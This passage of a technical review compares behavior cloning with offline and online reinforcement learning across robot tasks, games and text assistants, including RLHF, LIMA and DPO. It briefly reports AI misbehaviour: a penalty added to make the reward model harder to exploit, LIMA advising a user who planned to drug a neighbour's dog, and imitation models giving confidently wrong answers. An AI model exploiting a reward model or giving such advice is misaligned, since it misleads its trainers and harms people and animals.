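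In non-critical states, a learner with access to rewards needs to find only an action that is good enough. Cloning ignores rewards, so it tries to copy the demonstrator's choices exactly, including those that don't matter and any bad ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that one type of offline RL can do better than cloning if each attempt contains about one critical step on average. The proof covers a simplified case in which the records include every situation several times.

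Offline RL can also benefit from worse data. If a demonstrator sometimes strays from the path and fails, cloning copies the straying, while offline RL can learn from the failures what to avoid. To collect such data easily, Kumar and colleagues suggest cloning the expert, saving the copy's good and bad attempts, and training offline RL on everything.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with suitable noisy records, the bound on offline RL's loss grows with √H, where H is the number of steps in the task. The bound for cloning on expert records grows with H. If a task becomes 100 times longer, RL's bound grows tenfold and cloning's grows a hundredfold. But the √H bound guarantees little by itself, and the experiments are stronger evidence. The bound assumes that the total reward is at most 1, so no policy can lose more than 1, and √H is never below 1. Kumar and colleagues also measure the amount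 of data in single recorded steps. If one counts whole demonstrations instead, as Foster and colleagues do, the factor of H in cloning's bound cancels.

### Drawers, mazes and a simulated hand

In three of the tasks, a simulated robot arm has to open a drawer and pick up an object inside. In the easiest task nothing blocks the drawer, and in the other two a second drawer or a loose object does. A scripted program produced 5,000 successful recordings of each task, and a noisier version of the program produced another 5,000, many of them failures. In the maze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot walks to a target. The simulated hand has 24 degrees of freedom, and its demonstrations came from people. The table gives success rates.

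| Task | Cloning, expert records | Untuned CQL, expert records | Tuned CQL, expert records | CQL, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, nothing in the way | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Drawer, blocked by another drawer | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Drawer, blocked by an object | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Medium maze, one starting point | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% | not given |
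| Medium maze, varied starting points | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% | not given |
| Hand: hammer a nail (human records) | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% | not given |
| Hand: open a door (human records) | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% | not given |
| Hand: twirl a pen (human records) | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% | not given |

In the drawer tasks, the cloned policies were trained only on successful runs and still failed at least about two-thirds of the time. On the drawer with nothing in the way, switching from cloning to tuned CQL raises the success rate by about 19 percentage points, and then switching from expert to noisy data adds another 40. On the hardest drawer task, the same two changes add 9 and 62 points. Most of the gain therefore depends on having data that includes failures and near-failures. The comparison doesn't include cloning on the noisy data, so it can't show how much of that gain requires a reward.

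The advantage is much smaller elsewhere. With human demonstrations, tuned CQL is 7 points better than cloning at hammering, 7 points worse at opening the door and about equal with the pen. These differences are about as large as the spread between training runs. No method could pick up and move a ball with the hand, and none did better than about 5% in a larger maze.

On seven Atari games, CQL and behavioral cloning both learned from a million steps played by an expert RL agent. Tuned CQL beat cloning on five of the games, including Asterix, where it scored 80 and cloning scored 41 on a rescaled measure. It lost on Pong and Q*bert.

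These results depend heavily on tuning. Untuned CQL did worse than cloning in every row of the table but one. Kumar and colleagues tuned it without new trials, using a procedure they had developed earlier for detecting overfitting and underfitting. They gave cloning a different advantage by reporting its best version from any point in training. A team without their experience of CQL might well get the untuned results.

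### Why human demonstrations are different

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had found the opposite with human data. Their study introduced the robomimic benchmark and covered five simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can to a bin, fitting a square nut onto a rod, passing a hammer between two arms, and assembling a frame to hang a wrench on. They also tried three of the tasks on a real arm.

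One skilled operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each simulated task. For every task except the wrench, six operators of varying skill recorded another 300. For the two easiest tasks, Mandlekar and colleagues also trained an RL agent and saved its attempts at different stages of learning. They couldn't do this for the other tasks because the RL agent never solved them, even after substantial tuning.

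They compared plain cloning with a copy that had memory, in the form of a recurrent neural network that carries information from earlier steps. The offline RL methods included CQL and Batch-Constrained Q-Learning (BCQ), which chooses among actions similar to those in the records. The offline RL methods learned from a reward for completing the task, which the two cloning methods didn't use. These are the success rates when the policy received the exact positions of objects:

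| Task and source of records | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, RL agent | 65.3% | 70.7% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| Can, RL agent | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Can, one skilled person | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% | 38.0% |
| Nut, one skilled person | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Hammer, one skilled person | 17.3% | 71.3% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Can, six people | 86.0% | 100% | 62.7% | 22.0% |
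| Nut, six people | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% |
| Hammer, six people | 11.3% | 65.3% | 2.6% | 0% |

BCQ did best of these four on the RL agent's records, but cloning with memory did best on every set of human records shown. On the wrench task, however, memory lowered cloning's success from 29.3% to 19.3% when the policy used exact positions, and raised it from 20.0% to 67.3% when the policy used camera images.

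Mandlekar and colleagues point to several ways in which people differ from programs:

- People act on what happened earlier as well as on what they see now. For example, an operator who has just missed the nut may pause before trying again, while one who has just arrived closes the gripper. If the arm is in the same place both times, a policy without memory can't tell these situations apart. An RL agent that chooses actions from the current observation alone doesn't create this problem.
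- Different people use different strategies. They also vary in skill, and the weaker operators took longer and made more errors, such as missed grasps.
- A partly trained RL agent tries many good and bad actions in similar situations, which is what a method that estimates the value of each action needs. A human operator mostly tries to do the task properly.

The last difference suggests that offline RL may have lacked failures to learn from. Mandlekar and colleagues tested this with the can task. From each of 100 starting positions, an operator recorded one success and one failure, in which the arm tossed the can outside the bin. Although a method that uses rewards should easily learn which half to follow, BCQ succeeded only 44.7% of the time and CQL 6.0%, compared with 64.0% for plain cloning and 70.0% for cloning with memory. IRIS, which combines value estimates with memory, reached 75.3%.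 Failures alone were therefore not enough for offline RL to outperform cloning, and memory seems to help.

Memory also made flawed demonstrations more useful. When Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 demonstrations by the least experienced operators to 100 by the best, the success rate of plain cloning on the nut task fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, while that of cloning with memory rose from 66.0% to 73.3%. But extra information can make a cloned policy worse, as the brake light did in the earlier driving example. When the researchers added more measurements of the arm's joints and speed to the input of policies that received exact object positions, success rates fell by a relative 49% to 88%.

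CQL failed almost completely on the nut and hammer tasks, but solved the drawer tasks about nine times in ten. The two studies differ in data source, tasks and tuning, so this gap can't be traced to a single cause. The closest comparison is on Kumar's human demonstrations, where tuned CQL and cloning performed about equally well. The robomimic results are also five years old and concern particular algorithms. Researchers still use the six-person recordings to test new offline RL methods, including *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

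All the robomimic figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tested many saved versions of each policy in the simulator and reported the best. Choosing a version by its prediction error on held-out demonstrations, or taking the last one, reduced success by 10% to 100%. Someone training a real robot often can't test every version, so choosing one is a problem for cloning too.

### Using rewards only to choose what to copy

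In the paired test with good and bad can recordings, a developer could delete the failures and clone the rest. This is *filtered cloning*, in which the developer ranks the recorded attempts by total reward and copies only the best few percent. In a separate robomimic test, cloning with memory succeeded 99.3% of the time after training on 100 demonstrations of the can task by the two best operators. The operators differed from those in the paired test, but the result suggests that a simple filter would have beaten every offline RL method there.

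The main drawback of filtering is that it discards data. Keeping the best tenth of 1,000 recordings leaves 100, and even a failed attempt may contain useful steps. Return-conditioned cloning trains on all the recordings. *Decision Transformer* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), the best-known example, trains a transformer to predict each action from the recent history and the total reward still to come in that recording. When the policy runs, the user specifies a high reward, and the model predicts the actions that went with high rewards in its training data.

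Neither method separates luck from skill. In the toy car example, copying only the 10-point drives and asking a return-conditioned copy for 10 points both average about 8.8 points, because both imitate the lucky passes on the right. In *When Does Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning Work for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that the guarantees for return-conditioned learning require a nearly deterministic world, along with other conditions stronger than those classic RL methods need.

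They also have trouble with *stitching*, which means combining parts of different recordings. Suppose some recordings start at A, pass through a crossing, B, and never reach the goal. Others start at C, pass through B and reach the goal. Filtering throws away every recording that starts at A, and return-conditioned cloning has no example of a successful run from there. Q-learning can learn from the second group that B is valuable, and then that going from A to B is a good idea.

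A further compromise estimates the value of each recorded action and adjusts the copy once:

new π(a | x) ∝ copied π(a | x) × exp(k × advantage of a)

The strength of the adjustment is set by k. At the branch, "left" is worth 5 and "right" is worth 3, and the drivers' average is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6. The advantages are +1.4 for left and −0.6 for right. The probability of going left rises from 30% to 76% with k = 1, and to 96% with k = 2. This adjustment works better than filtering because the value estimate averages over lucky and unlucky drives.

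Kumar and colleagues found that one such adjustment often wasn't enough when the records were poor. On noisy Atari data, it scored 26 on Breakout and 30 on Asterix, while CQL scored 87 and 158. It did slightly better than CQL on Pong and Q*bert. The simple methods seem to work best when the records already contain complete, reliably good attempts, and full offline RL when a good policy has to be assembled from parts of different attempts.

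### Go: from human games to self-play

All these comparisons used fixed records. Games also allow millions of new attempts, which is why the best-known successes of RL come from them. For AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI's Minecraft agent, the developers either measured the copied policy before RL improved on it or trained a comparable policy by copying.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained AlphaGo's first network to imitate human moves in 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. It predicted the human move 57.0% of the time in games it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then improved the imitation network with a policy gradient by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. The improved network won more than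 80% of its games against the original.

Without looking ahead, the RL network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program that simulated 100,000 continuations per move. An earlier network from another group, trained only on human moves, had won 11%. RL accounts for only part of this gap, because AlphaGo's own imitation network predicted moves much better than earlier networks did.

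During matches, AlphaGo searched several turns ahead through promising moves. The network that copied human moves was better at proposing moves for this search than the RL network. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of good moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one. RL was more useful for judging positions. A value network trained on 30 million positions from the RL network's games predicted who would win. The combined system beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0.

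A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped the human games. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and improved as follows:

1. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these suggestions to run 1,600 simulations and arrives at better move probabilities.
3. The program plays against itself using the search, and the rules determine the winner.
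4. The network trains to match the search's move probabilities and to predict the winner. The better network then makes the next search stronger.

The part of the training loss for choosing moves has the same form as the loss in behavioral cloning, but the demonstrations come from the program's own search, which keeps improving.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 60.4% of human moves and was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at the beginning of training. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, although it remained worse at predicting human moves. This is direct evidence that a network that imitates human players more accurately does not always play better.

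After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human data. According to DeepMind (2017), Master had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Master also used hand-designed inputs and other components that AlphaGo Zero lacked, so the match doesn't prove that starting from human games was a handicap.

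Go suits self-play reinforcement learning almost perfectly. The program was given the exact rules, so its search could work out the position after any sequence of moves. The rules also gave a definite winner after at most 722 moves. The program played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 per second, and a loss used up only computation. For a Go opponent aimed at casual players, a program trained only to copy human moves could still have been enough.

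### StarCraft II: good players and Grandmasters

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players manage an economy and an army in real time. DeepMind (2019) announced the first version of AlphaStar in January of that year. After learning only from human games, its network won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which DeepMind rated at around gold level for a human player.

By the autumn, DeepMind had tested three stages of a newer version against people on the game's official server. The Register (2019) quotes the ratings from the published paper:

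| Version of AlphaStar | Position among human players |
|---|---|
| Trained only on human games | top 16% |
| Midway through RL | top 0.5% |
| Final | top 0.15% on average |

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's playable races. Copying human play alone made the agent better than most players, with about one in six at its level or above. RL then made it competitive with the best players, with about one in 670 at its level or above.

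The RL stage used a league in which agents played each other and developed strategies and counter-strategies. As in Go, the game could run without people and always produced a result. DeepMind (2019) explains that the league started with agents trained on human games, so AlphaStar, unlike AlphaGo Zero, doesn't show that RL could have reached the same level from random play. Its rise from the top 16% of players to the top 0.15% shows how much RL improved an agent that already imitated humans well.

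### Minecraft: learning from unlabeled video

Minecraft has no single score, and making an advanced tool takes a long chain of steps. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (VPT; Baker and colleagues, 2022) started from online videos of people playing. These videos show the screen but not the players' key presses and mouse movements, so they aren't complete demonstrations. The researchers paid people to play, recorded about 2,000 hours of their games and inputs, and trained a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. They used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained an agent to imitate the labeled actions.

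A model trained to imitate human Minecraft players learned to cut down trees, turn the wood into planks and build a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds. A diamond pickaxe takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. After further imitation of early-game play, then RL with rewards for each item on the way to the pickaxe, the model made one in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts.

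That is a low success rate, but RL from a random start earned almost no reward, even with rewards for intermediate items. Random actions rarely collect even the first log. The copied policy provided behavior that RL could reinforce. To keep the agent from forgetting these skills during RL, the researchers penalized it for moving away from the copied policy. Software could easily run the game and detect when the agent obtained an item, but the agent needed human demonstrations to reach those rewards.

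### Cloning across a thousand games

RL usually needs separate preparation for every game. *Pixels to Play* (2025) explains that developers have to connect to the game's software to extract a reward, such as the score or the winner, and that RL players are therefore typically limited to one game. Cloning needs only recordings, so researchers can train a single model on many games.

*NitroGen* (2026) takes this much further, with 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Its developers reconstructed the players' inputs from the videos and trained a model on them by behavior cloning. The footage is spread unevenly, so the model has much more to copy in some kinds of game than in others. Action role-playing games make up 34.9% of the hours, and platform games another 18.4%. While 846 games have more than an hour of video, only 91 have more than 100 hours. Just 15 have more than 1,000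 hours, and they account for more than a third of all the footage.

Small projects can also use cloning. *Cortex* (2026) describes a compact cloned agent for the shooting game Quake that uses visual features from an existing model, which is left unchanged during training. The paper's single author built the agent with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

More demonstrations don't always lead to better play. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tests imitation in Klask, a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. A small network trained on 80,000 steps of human play learned to follow the ball, but its peg kept ending up against the walls, where the human players' pegs rarely went. Once a collision pushed the peg into an unfamiliar position, the policy could not recover. The same kind of drift occurred in Bagnell's driving game.

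The researchers then trained copies on between 80,000 and 5 million steps of synthetic play, with five training runs for each dataset size. The copies trained on the most data imitated the expert better, touching the ball more often and reacting faster. But at every dataset size, the copies' goal difference per episode was about 0.015 lower than the expert's. This gap is small, about one goal in 67 episodes, but it did not measurably narrow with sixty times as much data. The network had two layers of 64 units, so the plateau may reflect its small size rather than a limit of cloning itself.

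## Experiments with text assistants: demonstrations against feedback

Most requests to a text assistant, such as those for a birthday poem or advice, have no score like the ones in games, so researchers usually show two answers to a person or another language model and ask which is better. These tests show how well a model can handle ordinary requests by copying human text, and how much RL from human feedback (RLHF) adds. Most of them date from 2020 to 2023. The models are long out of date, but comparing two versions of the same model is still useful for judging the methods.

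### Steering a base model with a prompt

A base model has learned only to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a request isn't always an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts instead, which is a plausible continuation if the request came from a list of writing exercises.

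The simplest remedy is to change the text the model has to continue, without changing the model's parameters. A *few-shot prompt* puts example requests with good answers before the new request, so that another good answer becomes the likely continuation. Raters preferred GPT-3's answers with such a prompt to its answers without one.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared carefully prompted base models with fine-tuned versions of the same models. Their prompt takes up about 1,000 tokens. It describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant and then gives three requests with answers. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to 200 harmful ones. These are the average scores over six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety, on a scale from 1 to 5:

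| Base model | Simple template, no examples | Full prompt | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

Prompting the two stronger base models worked slightly better than the developers' own fine-tuning. But this isn't a clean test of copying people, because Lin and colleagues wrote their example answers in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, both trained with RLHF. Those assistants tend to restate the question, give a numbered list and end with a friendly summary. With plainly written examples and no description of the assistant, Llama-2 7B scored only 3.18. The prompted models got their facts from pretraining but their style from assistants trained with RL, and a GPT-4 judge may favor answers that resemble its own.

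Repeating the experiment today would produce results that are even harder to interpret. By 2023, people had posted tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations online, so a base model trained on newer web pages may have learned to imitate such an assistant before anyone writes a prompt.

Lin and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had the RLHF version of Llama-2 7B answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the RLHF version's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were often words like "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while names and figures mostly matched its first choice. The differences were largest at the beginning of an answer.

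These percentages measure how much of the text fine-tuning leaves unchanged, but not how much the changes matter to a user. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and one of them may determine whether the answer is helpful or a refusal. The test also gives the base model the RLHF version's opening words, which are the part of the answer the base model is least likely to write by itself.

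The prompted models were still weak at mathematics and programming, as were the fine-tuned open models in the study. Lin and colleagues don't recommend replacing fine-tuning with a prompt for those tasks.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested how few demonstrations an assistant needs. They took Meta's LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, without any RL:

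- 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites
- 200 how-to articles from wikiHow
- 150 stories and poems from a writing forum on Reddit
- 200 requests that the researchers wrote and answered themselves
- 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks

LIMA is a much purer case of copying people than the prompting experiment, though the researchers were very selective about what to copy. They kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer, had a score of at least 10, and was not too short, too long or written in the first person. This resembles filtered cloning, with users' votes in place of a reward.

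Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other assistants from April 2023:

| Other assistant | LIMA's answer was better or equally good |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% |

Ties count in LIMA's favor here, so the workers still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA beat DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, outright, but the two had different base models, so this doesn't show that 1,000 demonstrations are better than RLHF. LIMA also beat a version of the same LLaMA model trained on the 52,000 machine-written examples in the Alpaca dataset.

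The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable. The other six failed to do what the user had asked. A 12% failure rate may be acceptable to a person who wants help with a recipe or a letter, but it is probably too high for a commercial product.

Zhou and colleagues explain the results with the *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Their best evidence comes from conversations. All 1,000 training examples had a single turn, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 sample conversations and retrained from the base model, it failed on only one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are far too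 few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so the base model must already have had most of the skill.

Training a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's grades of its answers. Removing the quality filters lowered the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA was much less dependable with harmful requests. Only 13 of its training examples showed how to refuse one. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and in one case it advised a user who planned to drug a neighbor's dog. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a weak answer. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test requests themselves, and the groups that wrote the training and test requests had been in close contact, so the test may have been easier than one written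 by strangers.

As fine-tuning went on, LIMA's prediction error on held-out human answers rose while its own answers got better, so the researchers had to choose the best version by reading what each one wrote. This mismatch between prediction error and performance also affects robots.

A widely used assistant trained without RL would be stronger evidence than a research model. One commentator inferred that Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023 was trained this way, but an outsider's inference about a company's training methods is weak evidence.

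### What the raters missed

Crowd workers may also be poor judges of some answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, collected from public websites and chat servers. This is distillation rather than imitation of people, but it still tests what raters notice and what fine-tuning changes.

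Raters considered about 70% of the best copy's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But when the researchers ran standard tests of knowledge, problem-solving and programming, training on the broad collection of answers had not improved on the base model's results in any of them, and had made some results worse.

The researchers also built a narrow dataset of about 6,000 short factual questions, with answers by ChatGPT, to match one particular test. These are the scores on that test, called Natural Questions:

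| Training after the base model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow dataset of factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow dataset closed about a third of the smaller model's gap with ChatGPT and nearly two-thirds of the larger model's. The broad collection widened the gap for both.

The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, the copy trained on the most data 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a copy answered a technical question in the same confident, well-organized way as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong. A rater without expertise or much time can easily miss such an error. When the researchers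 used GPT-4 as a judge, its preferences were nearly the same as the crowd workers', so replacing people with a model didn't solve the problem.

The findings of Gudibande and colleagues are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, though their tone is much more pessimistic. Both groups concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning brings out what a base model has already learned and adds little to it. Zhou and colleagues' model, LIMA, had 65 billion parameters, while the largest of Gudibande and colleagues' ChatGPT copies had 13 billion. Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model improved results far more than adding ChatGPT answers did. As Goldberg argued, copying a better-informed source can even do harm, because it may teach a model to sound sure of facts it never learned.

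A developer may also want the style itself. The copies became less toxic as they learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does. Imitation seems to work with little data if an assistant only has to be polite, stay on topic and organize its answers well. The crowd workers' ratings support this, but they don't show that the answers are factually correct.

### Summaries: copying the writers or pleasing the readers

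Measuring what RLHF adds requires comparing it with supervised fine-tuning on the same base model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They had about 123,000 posts with summaries by their writers, and fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to predict these summaries. They then added RLHF, for which they collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of the same post.

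The reward model gives each summary y a score r(y), and the predicted probability that people prefer summary A to summary B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). If A scores one point more than B, the probability is 73%. With two points, it is 88%. RL then maximized this score minus a penalty for moving away from the supervised model:

reward = r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the supervised model and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty makes the reward model harder to exploit and discourages π from always writing the same kind of summary.

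Raters gave the top score, 7 out of 7, to these shares of the summaries:

| Source of the summary | Share with the top score |
|---|---|
| Writers of the posts | 23% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | 20% |
| RLHF model, same size | 45% |

The supervised model scored slightly below the people it had copied, much as the theory of cloning predicts. The RLHF model earned top scores more than twice as often as the supervised model. Raters also preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

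The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for about a third of this advantage at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the writers' about 65% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues sampled from every model at a temperature of 0, which worked best. The supervised model therefore already benefited from choosing the most likely token at each step, but it still didn't outperform its demonstrators. Many of those demonstrators probably took little care over their summaries, and more careful ones would have set a higher standard. But people who can't easily write a better summary can often recognize one, and RLHF uses that ability.

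### InstructGPT and its supervised twin

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to general requests and turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank the models' answers. RLHF cost more than supervised fine-tuning, but both were cheap compared with pretraining:

| Training of the 175B model | Human data | Computation (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
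| Pretraining | existing text | 3,640 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts | 4.9 |
| RLHF | rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts | 60 |

In the best-known result, raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They also preferred the full-size InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. These comparisons don't show how much RL contributed, because the InstructGPT models were trained on both demonstrations and rankings, and GPT-3 on neither.

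Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model of the same size isolates the effect of the second stage, RLHF. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 73.4% of the time, plus or minus two percentage points. RLHF was a clear improvement, but raters still chose the supervised model's answer about a quarter of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. Raters preferred these models only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time to the supervised model, which was trained on demonstrations written for real users' requests. By this measure, replacing the public collections with those demonstrations helped about as much as adding RLHF afterwards. The public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted the model to write something or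 suggest ideas.

InstructGPT was trained on more human data than the supervised model it was compared with, because it used rankings as well as demonstrations. The researchers could have spent the money for the rankings on more demonstrations. LIMA's results suggest that this would have helped little, but they come from a different base model and a different grader. The InstructGPT experiment shows that RLHF improved the assistant, but not whether the improvement came from the extra human judgments or from the way RL used them.

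RLHF also had side effects. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public language tests, although mixing some ordinary pretraining into the RL stage removed most of the drop in scores. In a separate test of toxic language, the supervised model was the least toxic of the three main versions, but raters liked its answers least.

### Why use a reward model at all?

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It trains the language model to make the preferred answer, y⁺, more likely relative to the rejected one, y⁻, than it was in the starting model π₀:

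minimize −log σ( log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) )

This training is *offline*, because the model learns only from answers that people have already compared. In *online* training such as RLHF, the model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. In theory, the new answers shouldn't help, because a reward model can't add information about people's preferences.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that both methods arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the language model can express the same preferences and training finds the best solution. To see why, suppose that RL also rewards variety. The best policy then writes each answer with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the policy writes A about 2.7 times as often as B. Those odds equal a probability of 73%, which is also how often the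 reward model predicts that people will prefer A to B. Fitting the scores to people's preferences is therefore the same problem as fitting the policy's odds to them.

In practice, the online method does better. The researchers returned to the Reddit summaries, using the Pythia family of open models. They trained both versions with DPO, starting from the same supervised model and using the same settings and number of steps. The offline version was trained on the original comparisons. For the online version, the model wrote 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the model was then trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. An online round also improved a model that had already finished offline training, without any new human data.

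RLHF's better result in the 2022 InstructGPT paper may not have come only from its additional human judgments. In this experiment, both methods had the same human judgments, and the online method still did better. But neither method learned only from demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't repeat the comparison between SFT and RLHF.

The researchers considered five existing or plausible explanations and found none sufficient by itself:

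| Proposed explanation | Reason it isn't the whole answer |
|---|---|
| A model learns more from its own answers | The reward model labels them, so they contain no new human judgments |
| Online training keeps the model closer to its starting point | Both versions used the same penalty for moving away |
| More examples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the online examples barely helped |
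| Reward models can learn from more varied data | The online round still helped when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They do, but they are also better on familiar ones, which needs explaining too |

### The generation–verification gap

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Computer scientists call this a *generation–verification gap*. In a maze, a path is good if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a learner could learn this rule from a few examples. To produce a good path, the learner has to know which way to turn at every junction. Having 20 junctions with two choices at each gives about a million possible policies. Copying could require an example at every junction, whereas a learner that knows the rule can find a path by trying different turns.

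RLHF would then work the same way. The reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and RL uses computation to find a policy that satisfies it. Offline training has to work out the policy directly, so its search includes many policies that no simple rule would favor. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF's advantage should disappear, because the data would determine every choice. The researchers saw no sign of this within their dataset, where the gap stayed about the same size whether they used a small part of the comparisons or all of them.

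They tested the explanation in three ways:

- If judging is simpler than writing, a small judge should be enough. A reward model much smaller than the language model was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better.
- If writing becomes almost as simple as judging, the online method should lose its advantage. The researchers asked for summaries of only two words, and an online round then improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
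- If judging becomes as hard as writing, the advantage should disappear too. The researchers graded summaries by their overlap with a human-written reference. A judge would need to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could simply write it down. The online round brought no improvement.

The results of the last two tests have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement, and the comparisons between them came from GPT-4o rather than people. In the overlap test, the reward model may have scored summaries poorly because it had to do so without seeing the reference. All the experiments used one kind of task and fairly small models. The researchers claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

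If the researchers are right, demonstrations should be enough when writing a good answer is no harder to learn than recognizing one, or when there are enough demonstrations to determine nearly every choice the model makes. Short, routine replies may meet the first condition, but a long report probably meets neither. They expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that require planning.

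The same idea may apply even if a developer has only demonstrations. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* cites several studies in which a model learned a reward from demonstrations and then used RL to maximize it, with better results than plain next-token training. But having a model write its own text isn't enough to improve on SFT. The paper also proves that a simplified version of SPIN, which trains a model to favor the demonstrations over its own answers, makes the same updates as SFT on average.

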